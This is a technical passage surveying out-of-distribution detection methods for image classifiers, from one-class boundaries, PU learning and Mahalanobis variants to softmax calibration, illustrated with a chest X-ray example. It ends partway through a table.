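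These rules exclude only the exactly constant solutions. If the toy network has a second input feature, it can still give that feature a weight of zero and then accept any input whose first feature is close to 1. The training loss can't be used to detect this problem, because it can fall either when the network describes the data better or when it moves towards collapse.

Later methods tried other safeguards. PANDA starts from a large network pretrained on ImageNet and stops training early. *FewSOME* (Belton, Hagos and colleagues, 2023) pulls the network's outputs for the training images towards each other and towards an anchor, which is the initial output for one arbitrarily chosen training image. It freezes the anchor and leaves out bias terms. Trained on only 30 normal images, it performed on par with the best methods of the time on four image benchmarks, although most of those methods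 had trained on far larger sets. This fits Vapnik's argument well, since 30 images are far too few to estimate a density over pixels. But the network also started from ImageNet weights, and in each test only one class counted as normal.

On one of those benchmarks, photographs of industrial products, Belton and colleagues reported the best test-set result reached during training, as competing papers did. A user without labelled anomalies could not choose when to stop training this way, so such published results are probably optimistic.

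A more principled remedy comes from normalizing flows. *On Uniformly Scaling Flows* (2025) concerns flows whose determinant is the same for every input. With a standard Gaussian as the target, the loss for one input is

$$-\log\hat p(x)=\tfrac12\|f(x)\|^2-\log|\det|+\text{constant}.$$

The first term is Deep SVDD's squared distance, with the centre at zero. The second increases by d·ln 2 each time the flow halves all distances in d dimensions, so collapsing the data to a single point would make the loss infinite. The determinant is the same everywhere, so ranking inputs by density gives the same order as ranking them by distance from the centre. However, the model must again be a proper density, a requirement that boundary methods were designed to avoid.

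### Making negatives out of normal data

The network can collapse because no training example has to land far from the centre. A constant network would fail if the training set also contained negative examples, so several methods construct them from the normal inputs.

DROCC (Deep Robust One-Class Classification) looks for negative examples close to the data. It searches a thin shell around each training input for a point that the current classifier wrongly accepts, then trains the classifier to reject it. The search repeats as the classifier improves, so the negatives keep getting harder. The idea is that normal inputs lie on a low-dimensional surface and most directions lead off it, so a point a short distance away is very probably abnormal. The method depends on choosing the right distance. If the shell is too close, the classifier learns to reject normal images with a bit of noise, and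 if it is too far away, the boundary is loose. According to Belton and colleagues, DROCC outperformed Deep SVDD by up to 20% on some tasks.

CSI (Contrasting Shifted Instances) uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to two altered copies of one image and dissimilar features to different images. CSI treats strongly altered copies, such as rotated photographs, as different images, although they would normally count as copies of the same one. The network therefore learns features that distinguish an ordinary image from a distorted one. A new image scores highly if its features resemble those of some training image.

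Whoever picks the alterations has to know the domain. Belton and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits, where turning a 6 upside down makes a 9. For chest X-rays, a rotated copy is a good negative if the worry is a patient lying the wrong way round. It is much less obviously useful for a new pneumonia, which looks like an upright chest with slightly different shadows. Manufactured negatives replace the even-spread assumption about q with another guess, one that a person can at least inspect and change. (Collecting real outliers in advance is a guess of the same sort.)

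### Learning the boundary from an unlabelled batch

X-rays that arrive after training can provide real information about q. Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning extracts this information from the week's undiagnosed X-rays, using the labelled ID images as the positives.

Let π now be the share of the batch that is ID, as is usual in PU learning. (In Bayes' rule earlier, π was the OOD share, which is now 1 − π.) The classifier g gives positive values to inputs it accepts. Let loss(+) be the penalty on an input if the right answer is ID, and loss(−) the penalty if the right answer is OOD. With labels for everything, one would minimize the risk

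$$R(g)=\pi\,\mathbb{E}_P[\text{loss}(+)]+(1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_N[\text{loss}(-)],$$

where P stands for ID inputs and N for OOD inputs. The second average is unavailable because there are no labelled OOD images. But the batch U is a mixture, with density π p(x) + (1 − π) q(x), so an average over the batch is π times the average over ID inputs plus 1 − π times the average over OOD inputs. Rearranging gives

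$$(1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_N[\text{loss}(-)]=\mathbb{E}_U[\text{loss}(-)]-\pi\,\mathbb{E}_P[\text{loss}(-)],$$

and substituting this into the risk gives

$$R(g)=\pi\,\mathbb{E}_P[\text{loss}(+)]+\mathbb{E}_U[\text{loss}(-)]-\pi\,\mathbb{E}_P[\text{loss}(-)].$$

Every term is now an average over data the hospital has. The formula computes the penalty as if the whole batch were OOD, then subtracts what this wrongly adds for the batch's ID images.

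### Why a flexible network breaks the formula

The last two terms together equal (1 − π)E_N[loss(−)], which cannot be negative, but their estimate from a finite sample can be. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) showed that training flexible networks pushes this estimate below zero and leads to severe overfitting.

Suppose the batch has 100 X-rays, 90 of known conditions and 10 of the new disease, so π = 0.9. Let the loss be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Then E_U[loss(−)] is the share of the batch that the network accepts, and E_P[loss(−)] is the share of the labelled X-rays that it accepts.

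| Network | Labelled X-rays accepted | Batch X-rays accepted | Last two terms | Estimated risk | With a floor at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent detector | 90% | 83 of 100 | 0.83 − 0.81 = 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Perfect detector | 100% | 90 of 100 | 0.90 − 0.90 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Starting to memorize | 100% | 70 of 100 | 0.70 − 0.90 = −0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Complete memorization | 100% | 0 of 100 | 0 − 0.90 = −0.90 | −0.90 | 0 |

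The decent detector accepts 81 of the 90 known cases in the batch and two of the ten new ones. Its estimated risk of 0.11 is correct. The network in the bottom row has memorized which images came from the archive and which from the batch. It rejects all 90 known cases in the batch, which makes it useless, yet its estimated risk is far lower than the perfect detector's. If the loss has no upper limit, the estimate can keep falling indefinitely.

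Kiryo and colleagues' non-negative estimator, nnPU, puts a floor under the last two terms:

$$\tilde R(g)=\pi\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}_P[\text{loss}(+)]+\max\bigl\{0,\;\hat{\mathbb{E}}_U[\text{loss}(-)]-\pi\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}_P[\text{loss}(-)]\bigr\}.$$

The floor removes the reward for memorizing the batch, but it doesn't by itself make the memorizing network worse than the perfect one, because both have a risk of zero (last column of the table). The training procedure therefore also corrects for memorization. It works through the data in small portions, and whenever the difference falls below zero on one of them (or below a small tolerance), it takes a step in the opposite direction to raise the difference. As a result, training tends to hover around the point where memorization would begin. The floor makes the risk estimate slightly too high on average, but Kiryo and colleagues prove that this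 bias shrinks exponentially as the samples grow, provided the classifier still makes some errors on negatives.

They first tested this on handwritten digits, with even digits as positives, using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits. The network had hundreds of parameters for every labelled example. Without the floor, the estimated risk on the training data went negative, and the risk on test digits ended higher than that of an ordinary classifier trained on 100 even and 50 odd digits. With the floor, the test risk ended lower than both.

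In larger tests with 1,000 labelled positives per dataset, nnPU beat an ordinary classifier that had a few hundred labelled negatives on three of four datasets and roughly matched it on the fourth. These results are strong evidence that the floor stops the overfitting. They are weaker evidence about detection, because positives made up only 40% to 50% of the unlabelled data, whereas a hospital's batch may be 99% ID. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) still builds on nnPU to handle skewed class proportions and positives that are hard to tell from negatives.

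### What PU learning needs from the data

The derivation subtracts the ID part of the batch using the labelled images as a stand-in, so the two must follow the same distribution. Suppose influenza accounts for 10% of the archive but 30% of this week's known cases. Of the 90 known cases in the batch, 27 then show influenza, compared with the nine expected from the archive. The formula attributes the 18 extra cases to the OOD class, where they outnumber the ten cases of the new disease. A new scanner could have a similar effect on every image in the batch.

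The OOD inputs in the batch must also resemble those that arrive later. In an outbreak they probably do, since the same virus causes next week's cases. But a classifier trained to separate known conditions from one new pneumonia may well accept an image of a foot, because it was never trained to reject one. A one-class detector is at least designed to reject everything outside its region.

Finally, the risk contains π, which nobody at the hospital knows. Țifrea and colleagues had to give nnPU the true proportion in their experiments, which they count as oracle knowledge. Small errors in π matter a lot when OOD inputs are rare. If 99% of the batch is ID and the hospital assumes 95%, the subtraction leaves 0.04 p(x) + 0.01 q(x), so four fifths of the supposed OOD data is ordinary X-rays.

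Kiryo and colleagues tried values of π from 20% too low to 20% too high. Underestimates hurt more than overestimates, and on CIFAR-10 the highest value gave the best result. They suggest that a higher π makes the floor take effect sooner and so protects against overfitting.

### Finding novelties without knowing their share

Blanchard and colleagues showed that a detector can do without π altogether if it only has to rank inputs. Dividing the density of the batch by the density of ID inputs gives

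$$\frac{p_U(x)}{p(x)}=\pi+(1-\pi)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

As long as the batch contains some OOD inputs, the left side rises whenever q(x)/p(x) rises, so both ratios rank inputs in the same order. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best test for distinguishing ID inputs from batch inputs is also the best test for distinguishing ID inputs from OOD inputs, at every false-positive rate.

This reduces novelty detection to Neyman-Pearson classification, training a classifier to miss as few members of one class as possible while keeping false alarms on the other below a fixed limit. The hospital treats the archive as one class and the entire batch as the other, even though most of the batch belongs with the archive. Any algorithm for Neyman-Pearson classification can be used, and its guarantees also apply to novelty detection, whatever the new disease looks like.

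Suppose again that a measurement's range has three equal parts, which hold 70%, 25% and 5% of the familiar images, and that 90% of the new disease's images fall in the middle part and 5% in each of the others. A density detector allowed to reject 5% of familiar images flags the third part and catches 5% of the new cases. No single X-ray in the middle part looks unusual, but in a batch with π = 0.9 that part holds 31.5% of the images instead of the expected 25%, while neither of the other parts holds more than expected. Flagging a random fifth of the middle part also rejects 5% of familiar images, but it catches 18% of the new cases.

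The guarantee weakens when novelties are rare. In Blanchard and colleagues' bound, an error in separating the archive from the batch can raise the share of novelties missed by 1/(1 − π) times as much, where π is the share of the batch that isn't new. If 1% of the batch is new, that factor is 100. A flexible network can also memorize the two sets, even under their theory. Țifrea and colleagues tried a network of this kind as an alternative to nnPU and stopped its training early to limit memorization.

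A hospital may still want to know π to judge how large an outbreak is, but the data cannot determine it without a further condition. A batch with 90% known conditions and 10% new disease is identical to one with 80% known conditions and 20% of a "novelty" that is itself half known conditions and half new disease. Blanchard and colleagues require the novelty distribution to be proper, meaning that it is not a mixture that includes some share of the ID distribution. π is then unique and equals the largest ID share that fits the data. Roughly, there must be some kinds of familiar image that the new disease almost never produces. The three-part example does not meet this condition, because 5% of the new disease's images fall even in the most familiar part. With unlimited data, the hospital would estimate the ID share as 63.5/70, or 0.907, instead of the true 0.9.

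Any detector gives a one-sided bound on π. If it accepts 95% of cases of known conditions but only 90% of the batch, the ID share can be at most 0.90/0.95, so at least 5% of the batch is new. This calculation ignores chance, which matters in small batches and which Blanchard and colleagues' full bound accounts for. Among 990 known cases, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate flags about 50, give or take seven, so ten extra flags from a new disease would not stand out.

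They also prove that, at least for continuous data such as images, no useful bound exists in the other direction without assumptions about the novelties, because a new disease can be arbitrarily hard to distinguish from the known ones. With enough X-rays, a hospital can become confident that a new disease is present, but it can't rule one out however many it collects.

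## The case for using class labels to model the inputs

A hospital's archive has a diagnosis for every X-ray, but density and boundary methods don't use these labels. This can make the inputs harder to model than necessary, because labels can split a complicated P(X) into simpler distributions P(X|Y), one for each diagnosis. Suppose a measurement clusters around 0 for one condition and around 10 for another, with a standard deviation of 1 in each and equally many X-rays of both. A single Gaussian fitted to all the measurements has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 5.1, so its density is highest at 5, where there are almost no training images. With one Gaussian per condition, a value of 5 is five standard deviations from either mean, so a detector would flag it.

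Labels also help by shaping the features. A classifier that separates lung conditions must give X-rays of the same condition similar features, even if their pixels differ, and keep different conditions apart. The distance between features then partly reflects what the images show. Ideally, the features of a new disease will be far from all the known clusters, but training does not guarantee this because it only separates the known conditions.

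### The Mahalanobis method step by step

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied both ideas to classifiers that had already finished training. Their method runs every training image through the classifier and averages the features e(x) within each class to get the class mean μ. It then measures how the features vary around their own class means, and pools all N training images into one covariance matrix:

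$$\Sigma=\frac1N\sum_{c}\;\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\bigl(e(x_i)-\mu_c\bigr)\bigl(e(x_i)-\mu_c\bigr)^{\top}.$$

For a new image, the score is minus the smallest squared Mahalanobis distance, (e(x) − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(e(x) − μ), to any class mean.

One practical reason to share a covariance matrix across classes is that a single class may have too few images to estimate its own. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has 2,048 features, and ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class. A covariance matrix estimated from 1,300 points in 2,048 dimensions has no inverse, so the distance would be undefined. Pooling the images from all 1,000 classes avoids this problem.

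A two-dimensional example shows what the covariance matrix does. Suppose condition A has its mean at (0, 0) and condition B at (8, 5). Within each condition, the first feature has a variance of 16 and the second a variance of 1, and the features are uncorrelated.

| New image | Features | Euclidean distance to A and B | Squared Mahalanobis distance to A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | (7, 0) | 7.0 and 5.1 | 3.1 and 25.1 |
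| Image 2 | (0, −4) | 4.0 and 12.0 | 16.0 and 85.0 |

By Euclidean distance, image 2 is more familiar, because it is 4.0 from its nearest mean while image 1 is 5.1 from its own. Mahalanobis distance reverses the order. Image 1 differs from A in the feature that varies a lot, and if the features are Gaussian, about 22% of A's X-rays are further out. Image 2 is four standard deviations away in the feature that hardly varies, and only about one in 3,000 of A's X-rays is further out. Which condition is closest to image 1 also depends on the distance used.

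### Why this is not a measure of label uncertainty

Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian assumption by a connection with the softmax function. Expanding the log-density of a class gives

$$\log p(e\mid c)=\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}e-\tfrac12\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c-\tfrac12e^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}e+\text{constant}.$$

The third term is the same for every class, so it cancels when Bayes' rule turns these densities into label probabilities. The remaining terms are linear in e and have the same form as a softmax classifier's last layer.

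The converse doesn't hold, because any factor common to all the class densities would cancel too, so a softmax classifier can work perfectly even if its features are far from Gaussian. As further evidence for the Gaussian model, Lee and colleagues assigned test images to the class with the nearest mean and matched the softmax classifier's accuracy on three datasets. But accuracy mostly tests the boundaries between known classes, while a detector depends on distances far from all of those classes.

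The cancelled term also distinguishes this approach from predictive uncertainty. In the example, an image with features (40, −4) has the same label probabilities as one at A's mean, and the classifier gives A a probability above 99.999% for both. Softmax confidence therefore can't detect the first image, but a model of the inputs rejects it because its squared Mahalanobis distance from A is 116.

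This kind of model is easy to extend. Once doctors have labelled some X-rays of a new disease, the hospital can add the disease to the detector by computing one more mean and updating the covariance matrix, without retraining the network. This works only if the existing features distinguish the new disease.

### Tuning on the outliers

The full method of Lee and colleagues has two additions. It changes each image slightly in the direction that raises its score, and it combines the scores from many layers of the network. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) as OOD inputs, these additions made a large difference:

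| Detector | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.899 | 67.5% |
| ODIN | 0.967 | 13.5% |
| Mahalanobis, no additions | 0.939 | 45.5% |
| Mahalanobis, images changed | 0.983 | 7.7% |
| Mahalanobis, layers combined | 0.984 | 8.6% |
| Mahalanobis, both | 0.991 | 3.6% |

Without the additions, the method beat softmax confidence but not ODIN. Lee and colleagues tuned the settings of both additions using 1,000 images from each pair of ID and OOD datasets. They trained a small classifier to weight the layers, with OOD images as its negative examples, so it could learn which layers best distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers.

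Using outliers to choose which layers a detector relies on contradicts the premise of the problem, because a hospital has no X-rays of a new disease to make that choice with. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, Sastry and Oore (2019) add that a detector tuned this way doesn't transfer, so it needs retraining for each combination of training data, outliers and network.

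Because users may have no such images, Lee and colleagues also tried tuning on adversarial examples, which are familiar images altered slightly to fool the classifier. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and house numbers as the outliers, the AUROC fell only from 0.991 to 0.955. With a CIFAR-100 classifier, which has a hundred classes, it fell from 0.984 to 0.844, and the FPR@95 rose from 8% to 58%. The method was still useful without outliers for tuning, but its best published results depended on them. Later work mostly uses the last hidden layer alone, so there is nothing to tune.

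### Subtracting what all classes have in common

Even with good settings, the Mahalanobis method has trouble with near OOD inputs. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, looked for the reason by splitting the squared distance to the mean of class c into independent directions:

$$d_c(x)=\sum_{j}\frac{\ell_j^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

Here, ℓ is the displacement from the class mean in direction j, and λ is the variance of the training features in that direction. When a CIFAR-100 classifier was shown CIFAR-10 images, these OOD images were further from the class mean than the ID images in the 120 directions with the most variance. In the other directions, the two groups were about equally far from it.

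Those other directions hurt detection by adding noise. If there are 500 of them and the features are Gaussian, they add about 500 to the squared distance, with a standard deviation of about 32. A new disease that is four standard deviations away in a single informative direction adds only 16, which is hard to detect against that variation.

Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, also fits a "background" Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring the labels. It subtracts the distance d₀ under that Gaussian:

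$$s(x)=-\min_c\bigl(d_c(x)-d_0(x)\bigr).$$

The class Gaussian and the background Gaussian are almost the same in directions where the classes don't differ, so their contributions to the score cancel. Up to constants, the score is the log of the ratio between a class density and the background density. In terms of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the method replaces an evenly spread q with a guess that unfamiliar images follow the background Gaussian. But an image that is unusual only in the cancelled directions, perhaps because of a scanner fault, will look familiar.

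On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the subtraction raised the AUROC from 0.749 to 0.810, about the same as softmax confidence at 0.801. On a benchmark of DNA sequences, it raised the AUROC from 0.531 to 0.690. The plain method's AUROC there had fallen from 0.662 to 0.531 between 50,000 and 500,000 training steps, while the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%.

The subtraction doesn't always help. When Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a large pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-100, the plain distance reached 0.944 and the relative one 0.931. They suspect that fine-tuning had already removed most of the uninformative features.

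Another approach is to change the covariance matrix itself. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) tests this on near OOD images from the OpenOOD benchmark, with a small ResNet-18. The average FPR@95 fell from 73.3% to 62.5%, a clear improvement, but the method still mistook most of the unfamiliar images for familiar ones.

### Nearest neighbours instead of Gaussians

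Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested whether the features within each class were Gaussian and found that they weren't. Their detector doesn't assume that they are. It scales every feature vector to length one, finds the k-th closest training image to the new image, and uses −r as the score, where r is the distance between the two.

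This is a density estimate in another form. If k of the n training images lie within distance r on the surface of the unit sphere in m dimensions, the estimated density there is roughly

$$\hat p(x)\approx\frac{k}{n\,C\,r^{\,m-1}},$$

where C is a constant. Ranking by −r and ranking by this density give the same order. Applying a threshold gives a boundary around the region where training features are dense, so the method is also a boundary method. Its optimality proof assumes that OOD features are spread evenly outside that region, much as for density estimation on raw inputs. Labels enter only through the training of the network.

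On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the average FPR@95 was 54.7% for nearest neighbours and 87.4% for the Mahalanobis method. On CIFAR-10 the averages were 29.2% and 37.9%. The Mahalanobis method did better on three of the five CIFAR-10 test sets, including house numbers (9.2% against 28.0%), but its average was worse because it did very badly on the other two.

The choice of method in feature space still matters, because some boundary methods perform poorly even with good features. On CIFAR-10 features from a network trained with a contrastive loss that uses labels, Sun and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.979 with nearest neighbours and only 0.652 with a one-class support vector machine.

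Without scaling the features to length one, the FPR@95 on ImageNet was 61 percentage points higher. It is therefore unclear whether the main problem for the Mahalanobis method was the Gaussian assumption or the varying feature length.

### Mahalanobis++ and the length of features

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) gives good evidence that the length of the feature vectors is a large part of why the Mahalanobis method works well on some networks and badly on others that are just as accurate. On NINCO, a test set cleaned of images that belong to ImageNet's classes, the method's FPR@95 was 31.3% for one vision transformer and 58.2% for SwinV2-B, although SwinV2-B was the better classifier.

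If features are Gaussian and have many dimensions, the feature vectors within a class should have nearly the same length. In the networks that did badly, lengths varied far more, both within and between classes, and a shared covariance matrix then fits poorly. Suppose two equally large classes have variances of 1 and 99 in some direction, so the shared variance is 50. An image five units from the first class's mean in that direction should have a squared distance of 25 based on that class's own variance. With the shared variance, the squared distance is only 0.5, so the image appears typical of that class.

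In SwinV2-B, images with short feature vectors got good scores whether or not they were familiar. This also explains some failures, such as the detector accepting a plain black image, which produces little activity in the network and therefore a short feature vector.

Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance matrix and the distances. Müller and Hein tested it on 44 ImageNet networks with five OOD datasets each:

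| Detector | Average FPR@95 over 44 networks |
|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 52.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis with length-one features | 38.9% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% |

Scaling features to length one helped on 41 of the 44 networks, and two of the three exceptions already had well-behaved feature lengths. For SwinV2-B on NINCO, the FPR@95 fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. The same network went from failing 10 of 17 simple tests with synthetic images to failing none. On CIFAR-100, the average FPR@95 over eight networks fell from 52.5% to 44.1%.

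These results also change how to interpret the earlier ones, because the Gaussian assumption did not hurt detection on a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss once the feature vectors had equal lengths. On that network, the plain Mahalanobis method had an FPR@95 of 95.5%, compared with 47.0% for nearest neighbours and 44.5% for Mahalanobis++. With equal lengths, subtracting a background score also no longer helped on average. More than a third of the unfamiliar images were still accepted as familiar, which would be far too many for a hospital.

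Discarding the length of a feature vector also discards information that might help separate ID from OOD images. Sun and colleagues observed that ID images tend to have longer feature vectors than OOD images, but Müller and Hein found that this doesn't hold for networks in general, so the pattern needs to be checked before length is used for detection.

### Other shapes and other statistics

If the classes aren't Gaussian, one can also look for a better formula. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *CONJNORM*, use the exponential family, a broad class of distributions that includes the Gaussian and the gamma. Each member corresponds to its own measure of distance from the mean, called a Bregman divergence. They consider divergences of the form

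$$D(z,\mu)=\tfrac12\|z\|_q^2+\tfrac12\|\mu\|_q^2-\bigl\langle z,\nabla\tfrac12\|\mu\|_q^2\bigr\rangle,$$

where z stands for the features and the number q controls the shape. With q = 2, this is half the squared Euclidean distance, which gives a round Gaussian. The class density is proportional to exp(−D), and the method adds up the densities of all the classes.

To add them up correctly, the method has to divide each by its total volume. For Gaussians with a shared covariance matrix, this volume is the same for every class, so the Mahalanobis method can ignore it. For other shapes the volume can differ between classes, and Peng and colleagues estimate it by random sampling. They also treat another factor as constant, which is correct for the Gaussian, but for some other shapes this factor depends on z.

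They also point out that the smallest Mahalanobis distance isn't a true density, because it counts only the closest class. With ten equally common classes, including the other nine can raise the density by at most a factor of ten, equivalent to 4.6 in squared distance, whereas the choice of shape can change it by any factor. Peng and colleagues report that their method lowers FPR@95 by up to 13 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 28 on ImageNet, compared with the best previous method. The shape parameter also has to be chosen, and using test outliers to choose it would repeat the problem with Lee and colleagues' tuning.

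Sastry and Oore look at correlations inside the network instead of distances in the last layer. A layer of an image classifier has many channels, each responding to some pattern at every position in the image. If F is the matrix of these responses, with one row per channel, each entry of the Gram matrix G = FFᵀ measures how strongly two channels respond at the same positions. For example, if one channel's responses at three positions are 2, 0 and 1, and another's are 1, 3 and 0, their entry in G is 2.

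For each class, the method stores the smallest and largest value of every entry over the training images. A new image's deviation grows whenever an entry falls outside the range for its predicted class. If the range was 0.5 to 1.5, an entry of 2 adds (2 − 1.5)/1.5, or 0.33. The method divides each layer's total deviation by its average on held-out familiar images, then adds up the results over all layers. It also uses versions of G that emphasise strong responses. In effect, it learns a box-shaped boundary for each class, and it needs no outliers.

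Gram matrices capture texture and style well, which suggests they will fail when OOD inputs share the training data's textures. Țifrea and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.97 or more for the Gram matrix method on three far OOD tests. When the classifier had trained on five CIFAR-10 classes and the other five were OOD, the AUROC was only 0.67, compared with 0.79 for the Mahalanobis method. The new classes came from the same collection of photographs and presumably shared most of its textures.

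Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measure how much an image would increase the diversity of each class's features, without using an explicit density. Their diversity measure is 1 if all the features point in the same direction, and m if they are spread evenly over m perpendicular directions. The fast version keeps only the main direction of each class, so an image counts as novel if its features point elsewhere. This is close to measuring the angle to the class mean, so the method is more similar to distance-based methods than its description suggests. With 2,048 features, it needs about 2,000 multiplications per class, while a Mahalanobis distance needs about four million. Pasarkar and Dieng also report that it keeps its performance with only 1% of the training data.

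None of these changes can help against every kind of outlier. Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that if a new score reverses the order of even two images, it has a lower AUROC than the old score for some pair of ID and OOD distributions. In their experiments, they moved each image's features towards the known classes before scoring. One version improved the AUROC on validation data but reduced it on the target benchmarks, because OOD images could gain as much from the move as ID images.

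### What learned features gain and what they can lose

All these methods estimate a density or a boundary in a space that a classifier has learned. ResNet-50, for example, reduces a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels from 150,528 numbers to 2,048 features. This alone doesn't make density estimation easy, because by the kernel estimator's formula even the 512 features of a smaller network would require about 10^129 images. It helps more that the classes form compact clusters, which simple formulas describe tolerably well. For CIFAR-10, ten means and a shared covariance matrix over 512 features come to about 136,000 numbers, which 50,000 images can determine fairly well.

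The classifier may discard information that doesn't help it tell the known classes apart. If an X-ray of a new disease has the same learned features as one of a known disease, any detector that uses only those features gives both the same score, however well it estimates the density.

Hybrid models try to reduce this risk by training the classifier and the density model together. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Models with Deep and Invertible Features*, put a linear classifier on top of a normalizing flow f, so that a single pass through the network gives both parts of the joint density:

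$$p(x,y)=p\bigl(y\mid f(x)\bigr)\;p_Z\bigl(f(x)\bigr)\left|\det\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right|.$$

A flow is reversible, so its features keep all the information in the image, and the classifier was about as accurate as ordinary ones. *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (2019) also describes a reversible ResNet with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy as a standard one. Good classification therefore doesn't seem to require discarding information. But a reversible network has as many features as the image has pixel values, so the density model still has to work in high dimensions.

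*Hybrid Models for Open Set Recognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenHybrid, in which an encoder compresses the image and passes the features to both a classifier and a flow that estimates their density. The encoder need not be reversible. All three parts train together, so the density model also influences what the encoder keeps. The classifier stops the encoder from mapping every image to one point, a collapse that can occur in Deep SVDD. However, an encoder can also raise the density by discarding details that are hard to model, and a new disease may differ from the known ones in those details.

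## The case for measuring the classifier's uncertainty

A hospital that already uses a classifier may be able to detect unfamiliar X-rays without training a second model. The training data does little to constrain the classifier's answer for an X-ray unlike those it contains, so a good classifier should spread its probability over several conditions when given one. If it does, its output also shows whether to trust its answer, and the hospital doesn't have to model P(X).

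The simplest score of this kind is the maximum softmax probability that Hendrycks and Gimpel used,

$$s(x)=\max_k p_k(x),\qquad p_k(x)=\frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}},$$

where z are the logits. It costs nothing, because the classifier computes these numbers anyway. Unlike a density, it also responds mainly to what matters for the diagnosis. And a low score can reveal an X-ray of a known condition that the classifier is likely to get wrong, which the hospital also wants a doctor to see.

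This approach depends on the classifier being unsure about unfamiliar images. Ordinary training doesn't ensure that, because the loss is computed only on the training images.

### Calibration, with an example

A natural way to make confidence trustworthy is to calibrate it. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if

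$$P(\hat Y=Y\mid \hat P=p)=p\quad\text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1},$$

where Ŷ is the predicted label and P̂ is the classifier's confidence in it.

Suppose a classifier labels 100 X-rays of known conditions. It is 95% confident on 60 of them and gets 51 (85%) right. It is 70% confident on the other 40 and gets 26 (65%) right. The expected calibration error averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its share of the images. Here it is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, so the classifier is overconfident by eight percentage points on average.

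Guo and colleagues found that the large networks of the time were typically overconfident. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. In one run on CIFAR-100, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the predicted probabilities got worse.

Temperature scaling often repairs this. It divides all the logits by one number T,

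$$p_k(x;T)=\frac{e^{z_k(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)/T}},$$

and chooses the T that gives held-out labelled images the highest likelihood. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted labels and the accuracy do not change.

### Why calibration does not carry over to unfamiliar images

The probability in the definition of calibration is an average over ID data. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated, we can therefore replace its outputs with anything in a region of image space where ID images never fall, and it stays perfectly calibrated on ID data.

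For example, the classifier could be 100% confident everywhere in the region. If all OOD images fall there and the classifier is never completely certain about ID images, the maximum softmax probability has an AUROC of 0. The classifier could instead give each of the ten conditions a probability of 10% there. If its confidence on ID images is always above 10%, the AUROC is 1. Its calibration on ID data is the same in both cases.

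A classifier can also be calibrated and useless as a detector without any such tampering. Suppose influenza is the most common condition in the archive, at 30% of X-rays. A classifier that ignores the image and always outputs the archive's frequencies is always 30% confident and is right 30% of the time. It gives every image the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5.

An ordinary classifier can't be calibrated on a new disease. Every label it can give is wrong, so its confidence should be zero, but with ten classes its highest probability is at least 10%. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, therefore add a class for "none of these". They use a separate uncertainty score to find the 5% of held-out ID images with the highest uncertainty, assign them to the new class, and calibrate over all the classes together. This method needs no outliers, but it assumes that the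 familiar images with the highest uncertainty can stand in for unfamiliar ones.

Under covariate shift the old labels still apply, so calibration is at least possible. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under such shifts. Accuracy and calibration both deteriorated, according to the summary in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021). Temperature scaling fitted to the original data fell short, while methods that average several models did surprisingly well.

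### Why better calibration may not change detection

AUROC depends only on the order in which a score ranks images. With two classes, the maximum softmax probability is

$$\max_k p_k(x;T)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-|z_1-z_2|/T}},$$

which rises with the gap |z₁ − z₂| at every temperature. An X-ray with a gap of 4 has a confidence of 98% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 2. One with a gap of 2 has 88% and then 73%. All the confidences change, but their order doesn't. With two classes, temperature scaling can therefore repair calibration and leave the AUROC exactly where it was.

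With three or more classes, the order can change:

| X-ray | Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 8, 0 | 88% | 73% |
| B | 3, 0, 0 | 91% | 69% |

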